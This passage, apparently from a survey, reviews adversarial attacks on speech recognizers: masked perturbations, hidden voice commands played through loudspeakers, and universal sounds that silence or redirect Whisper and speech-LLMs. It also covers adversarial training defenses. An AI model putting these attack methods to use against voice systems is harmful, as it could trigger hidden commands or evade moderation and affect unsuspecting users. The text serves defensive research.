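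A defender can also calculate the bound for each recording from a chosen SNR, as Olivier and Raj do for PGD. If every sample of the perturbation is at the bound, ε = r × 10^(−SNR/20), where r is the recording's RMS level. At an RMS level of 0.05, an SNR of 40 dB corresponds to ε = 0.0005, and 20 dB to ε = 0.005. Xie and colleagues chose a 20 dB limit for their live attack because they argued that norm bounds track audibility poorly and that the ear responds to energy. But an SNR limit is itself a norm bound and shares some of the same faults.

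### One limit for speech and silence

Suppose a two-second recording contains one second of speech at an RMS level of 0.07, followed by a one-second pause with only faint room noise at 0.0005. The RMS level of the whole recording is 0.05, so a perturbation of ±0.001 has an SNR of 34 dB. The SNR is 37 dB during the speech but −6 dB during the pause, where the perturbation is twice as strong as the room noise. A listener may well notice a hiss when the speaker stops.

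The defender would have to lower ε to 0.00025 to bring the perturbation 6 dB below the room noise, which would make the SNR 49 dB during the speech. If listeners fail to notice a perturbation 20 dB below the speech, an attacker could use ±0.007 in that half, 28 times as much, so no single value of ε suits both halves.

Segmental SNR reveals part of this problem. *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) computes the SNR in decibels for each 16-millisecond segment of audio and averages the values. For the recording with the pause, this gives about 15 dB instead of 34 dB.

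Even segmental SNR counts energy at every frequency equally. Qin and colleagues use a standard formula for the faintest sound a person can hear in silence. It gives 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1,000 Hz and −5 dB at 3,300 Hz, where hearing is most acute. A 100 Hz hum can therefore go unheard even with hundreds of times the energy of a barely audible 3,300 Hz tone.

Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond $L_p$ clipping*, also object to L-infinity bounds because clipping a waveform at a fixed height changes its shape and adds harmonics, tones at multiples of the original frequencies, which listeners tend to find unpleasant. They conclude that audio attacks should not use this kind of clipping.

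### Hiding a perturbation under louder sound

A loud sound can make a quieter one at a nearby frequency inaudible. *Catch Me If You Can* (2021) gives the example of a television hiding the chirping of crickets. The masking threshold is the level, at each frequency and moment, below which other sounds become inaudible. MP3 compression uses this effect to discard sounds that listeners wouldn't hear. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used it to hide an attacker's perturbation by putting it where MP3 compression would discard sound.

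Qin and colleagues compute the threshold from the clean recording. They cut the audio into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples (128 milliseconds at 16 kHz), each starting 512 samples after the previous one, and measure the energy at each frequency. They then shift the scale so that the loudest component is at 96 dB. This fixed figure stands in for the playback volume, which can't be determined from the audio file.

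Qin and colleagues next find the maskers, the components loud enough to hide others. A masker has to be a local peak in the spectrum, lie above the threshold of hearing in silence, and be the strongest component within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the range of hearing into 24 bands that match the ear's ability to separate frequencies. Pure tones hide less than noisy sounds do, so they treat every masker as a tone to avoid overestimating what it hides.

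A spreading function then gives the reach of each masker. For a masker at level P and position b on the Bark scale, the threshold at a distance of Δ Bark is

$$T(\Delta) = P - 6.025 - 0.275\,b + \begin{cases} 27\,\Delta & \Delta \le 0 \\ \big(-27 + 0.37\max(P-40,\,0)\big)\,\Delta & \Delta > 0 \end{cases}$$

For a tone of 80 dB at 1,000 Hz, which is at 8.5 Bark, the formula gives these thresholds:

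| Distance from the masker | Frequency | Masking threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 Bark below | 720 Hz | 18 dB |
| 1 Bark below | 850 Hz | 45 dB |
| At the masker | 1,000 Hz | 72 dB |
| 1 Bark above | 1,170 Hz | 59 dB |
| 2 Bark above | 1,360 Hz | 47 dB |

A loud tone masks sounds above its own pitch more than sounds below it, and the louder the tone, the further up the masking extends. In silence, the hearing threshold at all five frequencies would be only a few decibels.

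To get the global masking threshold, Qin and colleagues convert the individual thresholds and the threshold for silence from decibels to energies, add them up and convert back. Two maskers that each give a threshold of 50 dB at some frequency together give 53 dB. The result, θ(k), is a limit for each frequency k in each window.

The attacker then adds a hinge penalty to the loss, so called because it is zero up to a point and rises from there:

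$$\ell_\theta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \max\big(p_\delta(k) - \theta(k),\; 0\big)$$

Here $p_\delta(k)$ is the level of the perturbation on the same 96 dB scale, and K is the number of frequencies. In the example, a perturbation level of 65 dB would add nothing to the sum at 1,000 Hz, where the threshold is 72 dB, and would add about 6 at 1,170 Hz.

### How the attacks use the threshold

Schönherr and colleagues attacked a hybrid recognizer built with Kaldi, an open-source toolkit. They scaled the gradient instead of using a penalty, multiplying it at each moment and frequency by factors between 0 and 1. These factors depended on the threshold and on how much room the perturbation had left below it, and the factor was zero where no room remained. A tolerance let the perturbation exceed the threshold by a set number of decibels. The table gives their results for 500 steps on speech.

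| Tolerance | Target WER | Average excess over the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No threshold | 2.1% | 10.1 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.7% | 4.7 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB |

The attack got harder as the tolerance shrank, but with up to 5,000 steps it failed on at most 9 of 100 recordings, even at zero tolerance. The perturbation never stayed entirely below the threshold, partly because a change at one frequency also affects neighboring frequencies.

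Qin and colleagues minimized the recognizer's loss on the target sentence plus α times the hinge penalty. Minimizing both from the start worked badly, because it is hard to push a large perturbation under the threshold while also fooling the recognizer, so they fooled the recognizer first and hid the perturbation afterwards. In the first stage, they limited the change to each sample, initially to 2,000 16-bit units (0.06). Every ten steps, they lowered the limit by at least a fifth if the recognizer was outputting the target sentence.

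In the second stage they dropped this limit and turned on the penalty, with α = 0.05. Every 20 steps, they raised α by 20% if the attack was working, and every 50 steps they cut it by 20% if it was not. This pushes the perturbation toward the threshold as long as the recognizer, Lingvo, still outputs the target sentence. The attack succeeded on all 1,000 recordings they tried, whereas Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the clean recordings without any mistake.

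Abdullah and colleagues claim that masking attacks of this kind work only on recognizers that compute a frequency spectrum as their first step, which would exclude those that read the raw waveform. The claim fits Schönherr and colleagues' method, which rescales gradients inside the recognizer's Fourier transform. It doesn't seem to apply to Qin and colleagues' penalty, which depends only on the perturbation and the clean recording. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Szurley and Kolter, 2019) also puts masking into the loss, for perturbations meant to survive playback in a room.

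### What listeners noticed

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded three who failed questions with obvious answers. Each listener wore headphones, judged 20 clips or pairs of clips, and could replay them as often as they liked. One group heard single clips and said whether there was any background noise. A second group heard two versions of a clip and picked the more natural one. A third group said whether two clips were identical.

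| Task | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Heard noise in a single clip | clean 19%, masked attack 23%, Carlini and Wagner's attack 66% |
| Preferred clean audio to the attack | masked attack 66%, Carlini and Wagner's attack 82% |
| Judged two clips identical | clean with itself 85%, clean with masked attack 76%, clean with Carlini and Wagner's attack 24% |

The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. A victim would hear only the masked version and have little reason to suspect anything. But when listeners could compare it with the original, they preferred the original 66% of the time, against 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that some people can hear the perturbation, although it is very hard to notice.

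Online studies probably underestimate what people can hear. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that researchers on Mechanical Turk have little control over volunteers' hearing or equipment, and that a claim of inaudibility needs a soundproof chamber and controlled headphones. Schönherr and colleagues tested 27 listeners in a soundproofed chamber. The listeners generally rated the original above the attacks, though they rated masked attacks above unmasked ones. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), most participants could tell a masked attack from the original, but 44% could not.

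Listeners could often hear the perturbation in a side-by-side comparison, but it did not make the speech noticeably harder to understand. Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 non-native English speakers to transcribe recordings of Wall Street Journal texts. Their WER was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the attacks, and none of them picked up the hidden sentence.

In the same experiments, SNR did not rank the attacks as listeners did. The mean SNR was 15.9 dB without masking, 21.8 dB with a tolerance of 20 dB, and 19.4 dB with no tolerance, the strictest setting. The perturbations were therefore louder relative to the speech at the strictest setting than at the 20 dB setting, but listeners gave the strictest setting a slightly higher average rating.

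### Which budget to train on

Norm bounds suit adversarial training because they make it easy to project the perturbation, or bring it back inside the budget, after each PGD step. An L-infinity bound needs only PGD's usual clipping, and an L2 or SNR bound requires multiplying the whole perturbation by one number.

Enforcing a masking threshold is harder because the windows overlap, so lowering every component to its limit usually produces a spectrum that no waveform matches exactly. Abdullah and colleagues tried this projection, using an approximate method to recover a waveform. Their attack succeeded every time on DeepSpeech and 76% of the time on Wav2Letter, a recognizer that reads the raw waveform. A penalty like Qin and colleagues' avoids projection, but α needs repeated adjustment over thousands of steps, while training with PGD-7 allows only seven.

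Norms also make results easier to compare, because an SNR of 27 dB means the same thing in any two papers, while a masking budget depends on the window length, the choice of maskers, the spreading function, the tolerance and the assumed volume.

The argument for masking budgets is that simple budgets exclude some perturbations that most listeners would miss and include others that anyone would notice. The masked attacks on Kaldi had average SNRs of about 18 to 22 dB. The untargeted tests described earlier used quieter perturbations, at 27 dB for Nafez and colleagues and 40 dB for Olivier and Raj, so a recognizer could pass either test and still be fooled by a masked attack. Lowering the limit to 18 dB would include such attacks, but it would also allow a constant hiss of ±0.006, about twelve times as strong as the room noise in the recording with the pause. Training the recognizer to withstand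 such audible noise might reduce its accuracy on clean speech.

Olivier and Raj saw no need to report results for the masking attack, because it sounds better than Carlini and Wagner's attack at a given SNR but doesn't succeed at a higher one. Omitting those results is reasonable if the defense holds at the SNR where masked attacks occur, but not if it has only been shown to resist attacks at 40 dB.

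Inaudibility may be too narrow a goal. People tolerate a good deal of noise in recordings, so an attacker can use a perturbation that listeners hear as a slight hiss and ignore. A recognizer trained only on inaudible perturbations could remain vulnerable to faintly audible ones.

No one appears to have published a recognizer trained on masking-based perturbations. The closest work is Dompteur, in which Eisenhofer and colleagues deleted everything below the threshold from the training speech, along with frequencies outside 200 to 7,000 Hz, and trained a Kaldi recognizer on what was left. The training data contained no attacks; the filtering was meant to force attackers to make audible changes. Schönherr and colleagues had already guessed that training on MP3 audio would move the weakness into the audible range without removing it.

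Removing the inaudible parts of normal speech raised an ordinary Kaldi recognizer's WER from 5.9% to 8.7%, so the recognizer had been relying on sound that people cannot hear. This reliance explains why masked attacks work so well. The retrained recognizer had a WER of 6.1% on filtered speech and 6.3% on unfiltered speech.

They then attacked it on 50 recordings, with full knowledge of the filter. All 50 attacks succeeded, but the mean segmental SNR was 3.4 dB, compared with 8.7 dB for successful masked attacks on the ordinary recognizer. When they raised the threshold by 12 dB to delete more sound, 2 attacks succeeded, at a segmental SNR of −15.6 dB. When they raised it by 14 dB, none succeeded, and WER on speech without an attack rose to 7.8%. In a listening test with 355 people, the attacks on Dompteur were clearly easier to notice than those on the ordinary recognizer.

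The paper's headline figure, that the filter forces attackers to add 24.33 dB of noise, comes from the 12 dB setting, where only two attacks succeeded. The attack may also have been weaker than it needed to be, because its gradient was zero for every component the filter was deleting. The gradient therefore gave the attacker no indication that making such a component louder could get it past the filter.

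An SNR limit of roughly 20 dB looks like the sensible starting point for training, with masked attacks added to the tests. A defender can easily fix the pause problem by computing ε separately for each short segment from the level of the speech there. In the two-second recording, a 20 dB limit would allow ±0.007 during the speech and ±0.00005 during the pause, and projection would still only require clipping each sample. The training attack could use masking too. The masking threshold depends only on the clean recording, so it would need to be computed just once, and Schönherr and colleagues' gradient scaling would fit into a seven-step attack. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025), which deals with software that removes noise from speech, describes an attack that combines a masking threshold with an L2 limit, and a defender could train on the same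 combination.

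## Attacks played through loudspeakers and attacks that work on any recording

The budgets described so far limit the change to a single audio file that goes straight into the recognizer. This setting doesn't cover over-the-air or universal attacks. In an over-the-air attack, a loudspeaker plays the altered recording and the recognizer's microphone picks it up, along with echoes and background noise. These attacks usually need much louder perturbations. In a universal attack, the attacker computes one sound in advance and adds it to any recording, including speech that nobody has spoken yet, so the same computation can be used for thousands of recordings.

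### What a room does to a perturbation

Sound reaches a microphone directly and also by way of the walls, floor and furniture, so the microphone receives many delayed and weakened copies of it. The room impulse response describes those copies. It is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single click. Write h(m) for the strength of the response m samples after the click, and M for its length. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *Imperio*, model playback as a convolution, which adds up the copies for a whole recording:

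$$x_h(n) = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1} h(m)\, x(n-m)$$

Suppose a room produces a single echo that is half as strong as the direct sound and travels 3.4 meters further, so it arrives 10 milliseconds later. At 16,000 samples a second, the microphone records x(n) + 0.5 x(n − 160), where x(n) is the direct sound at sample n. A 100 Hz tone repeats every 10 milliseconds, so the echo lines up with the direct sound and makes it 1.5 times as strong. At 150 Hz, the echo arrives one and a half cycles late and cancels half of the direct sound. This pattern of peaks and dips repeats every 100 Hz and shifts if someone moves the microphone. People can easily follow speech in such a room, but a perturbation that depends on the exact values of thousands of samples can stop working.

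The equipment also changes the sound, because loudspeakers reproduce some frequencies badly and microphones add noise. The recording starts at an unpredictable moment, so the recognizer's windows don't fall where the attacker assumed.

The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, which means optimizing the average loss over many possible distortions. It comes from research on images, where it produced a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from almost every angle. For sound, the attacker solves

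$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mathcal{H}} \Big[ L\big(\theta,\, (x+\delta) * h,\, p\big) \Big]$$

where p is the target sentence, * stands for convolution and $\mathcal{H}$ is a collection or distribution of rooms. Convolution consists of multiplications and additions, so gradients pass back through it to the waveform. Most attackers simulate the rooms with a method that treats each reflection as sound from a mirror image of the loudspeaker behind the wall. The simulator needs the room's dimensions, the positions of loudspeaker and microphone, and the reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB.

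An attacker cannot average over every possible room, so these attacks use a limited number at each gradient step. Qin and colleagues drew one new room at each step, Schönherr and colleagues kept each room for ten steps, and Protopopov used all 700 of his rooms at every step.

Qin and colleagues tested the method on Lingvo with 100 recordings, using 1,000 simulated rooms to compute the perturbations and another 100 to test them. Attacks computed without simulated rooms never produced the target sentence in the test rooms. For the attacks that used simulated rooms, they spent 2,000 steps finding a perturbation that worked in one random room and 4,000 more making it work in ten at once. In the second stage, they raised the limit on each sample by 300 or 400 16-bit units (about 0.01), and the attacks succeeded 63% and 65% of the time, respectively. In the same rooms, Lingvo transcribed only 31%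 of the clean recordings without a mistake.

Adding the masking penalty lowered the success rate to about 50%. On 19% of the recordings, the masked perturbation stopped working across rooms altogether. It is unclear from the paper whether the 50% includes these recordings. If it doesn't, the overall rate was about 40%. Listeners heard noise in 83% of the masked examples and in 6% of the clean recordings. All the rooms were simulated, and Qin and colleagues concede that their examples do not fully work over the air.

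### Playback in real rooms

Attacks played through real loudspeakers have mostly relied on short phrases, short distances or very loud perturbations. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *CommanderSong*, hid voice commands in songs and attacked a Kaldi recognizer. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, hid phrases such as "open the door" in four-second clips of music and attacked DeepSpeech. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, later tried using ordinary speech and full sentences.

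| Attack | Target | Distance | Loudness | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10 and 12 words | 1.5 m | SNR 1.3–1.7 dB | 60–96% of words |
| Yakura and Sakuma | 2–3 words | 0.5 m | SNR 0.2–13.4 dB | 10 of 10 plays |
| Schönherr and colleagues, unmasked | sentences | about 3 m | segmental SNR 3–8 dB | 0–5 of 20 examples |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues, unmasked | 4–9 words | 0.5 m | SNR 16 dB | no exact match |

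Yuan and colleagues define their success rate as the share of the command's words that Kaldi recognized, so 96% does not mean that Kaldi recognized the whole command in 96% of plays. They added random noise during the computation to imitate the equipment, but did not simulate rooms. When the same two commands were made for direct input, their SNRs were about 15 dB, so the added sound needed more than twenty times as much energy to work when played aloud. In a survey of 204 people, about 65% noticed something abnormal in the songs made for playback, but nobody identified a word of the hidden commands.

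Yakura and Sakuma generated their attacks using 615 impulse responses from databases of real rooms, random noise, and a filter that kept the perturbation between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, where ordinary equipment distorts little. Without the impulse responses, they could still make DeepSpeech output "hello world", but only with a perturbation louder than the music, at an SNR of about −4 dB. With them, the SNR was 9.3 dB for one piece of music and 11.8 dB for the other, so simulating echoes let them make the perturbation about 14 to 16 dB quieter. They played 500 intermediate versions of each attack and reported the quietest one that worked every time. The perfect success rate therefore shows only that such sounds exist, although an attacker who can test in advance would choose in the same way.

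The same examples worked when the researchers broadcast them over FM radio to a receiver in the room. Yakura and Sakuma point out that an attacker who hijacked a public-address system could reach every phone in a building with one playback.

Schönherr and colleagues created their examples using only simulated rooms, then played them in a real laboratory of 8 by 7 meters with adjustable acoustics. At most 5 of 20 examples in any setting produced the exact target. Results depended on how much of each echo was simulated. In the most reverberant setting, lengthening the simulated impulse response from 512 samples (32 milliseconds at 16,000 samples a second) to 8,192 (about half a second) lowered target WER from 92% to 69% and raised successes from none to 2. The longer response also took four times as much computation and made the perturbations about 4 dB louder.

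The researchers tried distances up to 6 meters and blocked the direct path with furniture. One in 20 examples worked even when the loudspeaker was outside an office with the door open. That rate may be enough for an attacker who can compute a batch of examples and pick the best.

Attacks that work in simulated rooms can fail in real ones. Ettenhofer and colleagues sampled eight new simulated rooms at each step, and their examples for "Please open the door" produced the exact phrase in 86% of simulated tests. None of the examples produced it in a small real office with the loudspeaker half a meter from the microphone. Average target WER across their phrases was 95% at that distance and 99% at 3 meters. The researchers suspect that the simulation left out something important, perhaps how the loudspeaker and microphone change the sound.

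Narrowing the simulated reverberation times to match the office raised their success rate to 8.4%. Schönherr and colleagues had found that adapting speech examples to the laboratory made them less accurate, with a target WER of 65%, compared with 42% for examples made for rooms in general. The recognizers, equipment and rooms all differed, so we can't tell from these experiments whether an attacker gains from knowing the room.

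Making a transcript wrong is easier than making the model output a chosen phrase. The untargeted attack by Liao and colleagues, replayed in a room and recorded on smartphones, gave a WER of 78%, compared with 7% for clean speech replayed the same way.

### Surviving the room or staying unheard

Unlike a perturbation made for one file, a perturbation that has to work in hundreds of rooms cannot rely on details that any echo would destroy. It can use only what survives in every room, and it also has to be louder than the microphone's own noise. Both requirements push the attacker toward louder sound.

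Qin and colleagues argue that a perturbation masked by speech in the file should stay roughly masked despite a room's echoes, because the room strengthens or weakens the speech and the perturbation alike at each frequency. But the masking threshold leaves too little energy for a perturbation that works in many rooms. In Schönherr and colleagues' experiments with the shortest impulse responses, masking raised segmental SNR from 7.6 to 11.5 dB but cut successes from 5 in 20 to none. An attacker can also make a perturbation quieter by accepting less reliability. Yakura and Sakuma could make theirs up to 6 dB quieter if they accepted sounds that worked in at least half of the plays.

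Protopopov found an apparent exception. Without the masking penalty, his attack never produced the exact target when a portable speaker played it to a laptop. With a small penalty, it succeeded in 4 plays out of 10. But he took the version without the penalty after one hour of computing, as soon as the attack worked in all the simulated rooms, and optimized the masked version for another 10.5 hours. The extra optimization may explain the improvement better than the masking does. When he left out room simulation, no play succeeded, with or without the penalty. Even his best version sounded like noise in the recording.

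### One sound for every recording

A universal attack looks for a single perturbation that does well on average over many recordings. The difference from the usual inner step of adversarial training is the order of the average and the maximum:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

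The left side uses one perturbation for all recordings, and the right side finds the most damaging one for each. With the same budget, the shared perturbation can never do better than the individual ones, so universal attackers often use larger perturbations to compensate. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) criticizes earlier universal attacks for adding so much noise that they spoil the audio. *DUAP* (2026) points out that universal attacks are better suited to live use because attacks on individual recordings take too much computation.

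The early universal attacks covered the whole recording. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) instead put a single 0.64-second sound before the speech, so the attacker doesn't have to align it with any words. The sound makes Whisper choose its end-of-transcript token first, which leaves the transcript empty. They computed a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models, using about five hours of audiobook speech. Each sound left the transcript empty for more than 97% of new audiobook utterances and more than 90% of those from talks, television and volunteers' recordings. Random noise of the same kind had no effect. The attack failed mostly on long utterances, and even then the transcripts were much shorter than normal.

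This attack could hide abusive speech from moderation software, or protect a private conversation from automatic transcription. It is easy partly because it needs to change only one decision, much like the language-selection attack described earlier. The end-of-transcript token also has no natural sound that different models would all have learned. When Raina and colleagues tested a sound made for one Whisper model on another of a different size, it silenced nothing. A sound trained on three models at once silenced two of them. Results also depended on the task. When they set the medium-sized Whisper model to translate speech into English, the sound made for transcription silenced between 11% and 51% of utterances, depending on the language.

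They call the sound imperceptible because it is short and no sample exceeds 0.02, but they report no listening test. A sound that stayed at that limit would be only 8 dB quieter than speech with an RMS level of 0.05, and nothing would mask it. Going by their description, it probably sounds like static, which a listener might well hear without finding it suspicious.

*Controlling Whisper* (Raina and Gales, 2024) used the same idea to make Whisper translate French speech into English when it was set to transcribe.

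| Length of the sound | Limit on each sample | Output in English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.64 s | 0.02 | 43% |
| 0.64 s | 0.2 | 62% |
| 5.12 s | 2.0 | 98% |

Ordinary audio never exceeds 1 on this scale, so the limit in the last row has almost no effect. For a given utterance, Whisper either translated as if someone had changed the setting or carried on transcribing French. An average score would hide this, because it could suggest that every transcript was somewhat worse. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) extends such attacks to language models that accept speech, and includes sounds that work only for speakers of one gender or language. A test on a narrow set of voices could miss these completely.

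Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, repeated the muting attack on two of the smaller English-only Whisper models. They cut the limit on each sample to 0.005, a quarter of the earlier limit, and the sound still silenced 95% of utterances on one model and 80% on the other. It also worked when shortened to about 0.4 seconds. Again, a sound made for one model had no effect on the other.

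They also tried two simple defenses. Mu-law compression, which telephone networks use, did not help, but a filter that removed frequencies above about 6.5 to 7 kHz weakened the attack. Most of their results come from single runs. The attacker also did not know about the filter, and one who did could include it in the gradient computation. Protopopov, as well as Yakura and Sakuma, already do this with filters that imitate loudspeakers.

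### What training against these attacks would take

A defender could copy the over-the-air attacker and average over several simulated rooms at each attack step. The compute needed to generate the attacks then grows in proportion to the number of rooms. By the earlier estimate, training with seven attack steps takes about a day per LibriSpeech epoch on one RTX 4090. An epoch would take about a week with eight rooms per step, and about a year and a half with 700.

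Sampling one room per step would avoid the extra computation, but a seven-step attack would then use only seven rooms. Ettenhofer and colleagues found that perturbations computed with a fixed set of 32 impulse responses succeeded in only 14% to 18% of new simulated tests. With 128 impulse responses, the rate was below 50%, compared with 86% when they generated new ones at every step. Their attack was targeted, and an untargeted one might need fewer rooms, but an attack with so few steps would probably still produce weak training examples.

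There is a cheaper way. Convolution is linear, so the microphone receives

$$(x+\delta) * h = x * h + \delta * h$$

which is speech with echoes plus a perturbation with echoes. A recognizer that withstands every perturbation of a given loudness on echoing speech will also withstand those that have passed through a room. The defender could therefore add echoes to the training recordings, as speech engineers already do to improve recognition in real rooms, and run ordinary PGD on the result. That needs one room per recording and hardly any extra computation.

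The main obstacle is the loudness of the perturbations. Nafez and colleagues trained on perturbations down to an SNR of 22 dB, where the perturbation has less than a hundredth of the speech's energy. In Yakura and Sakuma's successful attacks, the perturbation had between a twentieth of the music's energy and nearly as much energy as the music. Training against the worst possible noise at that level could greatly reduce accuracy on clean speech. It would also be too pessimistic, because it would include perturbations that work only if the attacker knows the room exactly. Averaging over rooms in the inner step would exclude those, so it may be worth the extra computation at high noise levels.

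Universal attacks take much less computing time to train against. Raina and colleagues needed 8.4 hours on an A100, a data-center graphics card, to compute their attack sound for Whisper medium. Divided among LibriSpeech's roughly 281,000 training recordings, that is about a tenth of a second each. Olivier and Raj's untargeted attack on the same model took two minutes per recording.

The defender can reuse an adversarial sound instead of computing it from scratch each time. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018), which deals with images, averages the attacker's loss over a batch, so many examples share one perturbation. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018), also on images, keeps a single perturbation throughout training and updates it once per training step. In its fastest form, one backward pass supplies the gradients that improve the weights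 and strengthen the perturbation. According to the survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), this adds almost no computation to ordinary training.

No well-known recognizer seems to have been trained against attacks played through simulated rooms or against universal sounds, although Yakura and Sakuma suggested adversarial training in 2018 as a response to their attack. Ordinary adversarial training would not cover the muting attack, because it only changes the samples of a recording, while the muting attack adds sound before the recording. The defender would have to add silence at the start and let the attack fill it.

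When the muting sound is at its loudest and precedes ten seconds of speech at an RMS level of 0.05, the SNR is about 20 dB, so a 20 dB limit on the whole file would just about allow it. A limit on each short segment, which prevents audible hiss in pauses, would rule it out because the segments before the speech are silent. A defender using per-segment limits would need a separate limit for the added sound.

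A recognizer might also learn to ignore the particular sound used in training but remain vulnerable to others. A fair test would require computing a new adversarial sound against the finished model, which takes about eight hours for a model the size of Whisper medium.

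## Training a recognizer on attacks against itself

The min-max objective leaves the defender to choose the starting weights, the attack, the budget and the share of ordinary speech in the training data, and researchers have made these choices differently. Their methods all reduce the damage from short attacks like those in the training data, but resistance to longer attacks varies widely. Even the best transcripts under a strong attack contain several times the usual number of errors.

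### The training loop

Most recipes follow roughly the same loop:

1. Start from a recognizer that already works on ordinary speech.
2. Take a batch of recordings with their correct transcripts.
3. Pick a budget ε, either a fixed one or a new random one each time.
4. Set the perturbation δ to zero or to faint random noise.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss on the correct transcript with respect to the audio. Move δ one step in the direction that raises the loss, then clip it to the budget. Repeat this K times.
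6. Hold δ fixed and update the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed recordings. Some recipes add the loss on the unaltered recordings.
7. Discard δ and take the next batch.

Joshi and colleagues started from a trained recognizer because adversarial training from scratch has trouble converging on speech. They don't explain why, but a plausible reason is that an untrained recognizer first has to learn which stretch of sound belongs to which letters, and attacking every recording can obscure the weak pattern it learns from. Starting from scratch may still work if the perturbations are small enough. Huq, Zhang and Hu (2023), in *MIXPGD*, appear to have trained from scratch with perturbations hundreds of times smaller than the largest that Joshi and colleagues used.

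The defender can perturb either the waveform or the features that the recognizer computes from it, such as Whisper's 80 log energies per time step. Perturbing the features skips a stage of the gradient computation, but a limit on features is a poor match for what a real attacker can do. In the earlier two-second recording, the speech has an RMS level of 0.07 and the pause has one of 0.0005. A waveform perturbation of ±0.001 changes the total energy of the speech by about 3% at most, but it multiplies the energy of the pause by about five, which raises the natural logarithm by 1.6. A limit of 0.1 on each log energy would exclude that change, while a limit of 1.6 would allow it but also let the training attack make any component of the speech five times stronger or weaker. Joshi and colleagues perturb the waveform and carry the gradients back through the feature computation, as do Nafez and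 colleagues.

Both teams train on untargeted attacks, although Joshi and colleagues test with targeted ones. Untargeted attacks don't require the defender to guess which sentences an attacker might choose, and they make better use of a small number of steps. A seven-step targeted attack makes the transcript wrong without bringing it close to the target sentence, so in training it would be an inefficient untargeted attack.

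The steps have to be long enough to reach the edge of the budget. Joshi and colleagues take seven steps of ε/5, enough to move a sample 1.4 times that far. Nafez and colleagues take ten steps of ε/4 and add momentum, so that each step follows a running total of the gradients so far instead of the latest one alone. With $g_j$ for the gradient at step j, the rule is

$$m_{j+1} = 0.9\,m_j + \frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert_1} \qquad\qquad \delta_{j+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta_j + \frac{\varepsilon}{4}\,\mathrm{sign}(m_{j+1})\Big)$$

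Here $\lVert g_j\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by it gives every gradient the same weight when it enters the total, and the factor 0.9 makes older gradients count less.

A recognizer trained with a fixed budget can be weak against other budgets. In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), a paper on speaker identification, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues warn that robustness drops when the attacker uses a different ε, kind of limit or algorithm. For their speech recognizer, Joshi and colleagues draw ε at random between 0.0001 and 0.02 on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 0.0001 and 0.0002 is as likely as one between 0.01 and 0.02. For speech at an RMS level of 0.05, this range corresponds to SNRs from 54 down to 8 dB. Half the draws fall below 0.0014, and 13% exceed 0.01.

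Training on attacks of random sizes doesn't protect against attacks under a different kind of limit. *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) found that PGD training was the best of several defenses but wasn't effective against attacks under an L2 limit. Such an attack can put most of its energy into a few samples, which an L-infinity limit prevents.

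The last choice is how much clean speech to include in training. Nafez and colleagues add the loss on the clean recording to λ times the loss on the perturbed one, with λ = 4. They varied λ in their full method, using Whisper medium on Polish. Raising it from 2 to 4 lowered WER from 25.9% to 24.2% under attacks computed on the public Whisper model, but raised WER on clean speech from 11.5% to 12.0%. At λ = 6, both error rates were higher than at 4. Joshi and colleagues' objective has no separate term for clean speech, but their random budgets may have a similar effect, because the faintest perturbations hardly change the recording.

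### Fine-tuning with a denoiser in front

Joshi and colleagues built their recognizer with K2, an open-source toolkit, and trained it on all 960 hours of LibriSpeech. Its neural network is a Conformer, a transformer with added convolution layers that pick up local patterns in the sound. Minimizing the training loss raises the probability of the correct transcript relative to competing transcripts, and gradients pass through the whole system back to the waveform.

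They also built a denoiser, a smaller network that takes in a waveform and returns a cleaned one. Its first layer turns every millisecond of audio into 128 numbers. The middle layers compute a mask, which scales each of these numbers up or down, and the last layer turns the result back into sound.

The denoiser trained on a stored set of attacks against the undefended recognizer, generated with 10 to 200 steps and both L2 and L-infinity limits. Computing the attacks once and storing them made the longer ones practical. The denoiser learned to turn each attacked recording back into the original. The training loss compared the spectra of its output and the original at several window lengths, partly on a logarithmic scale, which keeps loud components from dominating.

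An attacker can also compute gradients through the denoiser, so Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned it with the recognizer's own loss on new PGD-7 attacks against the denoiser and recognizer together. They updated both networks in one version and only the denoiser in another. They compared these with a recognizer fine-tuned without a denoiser.

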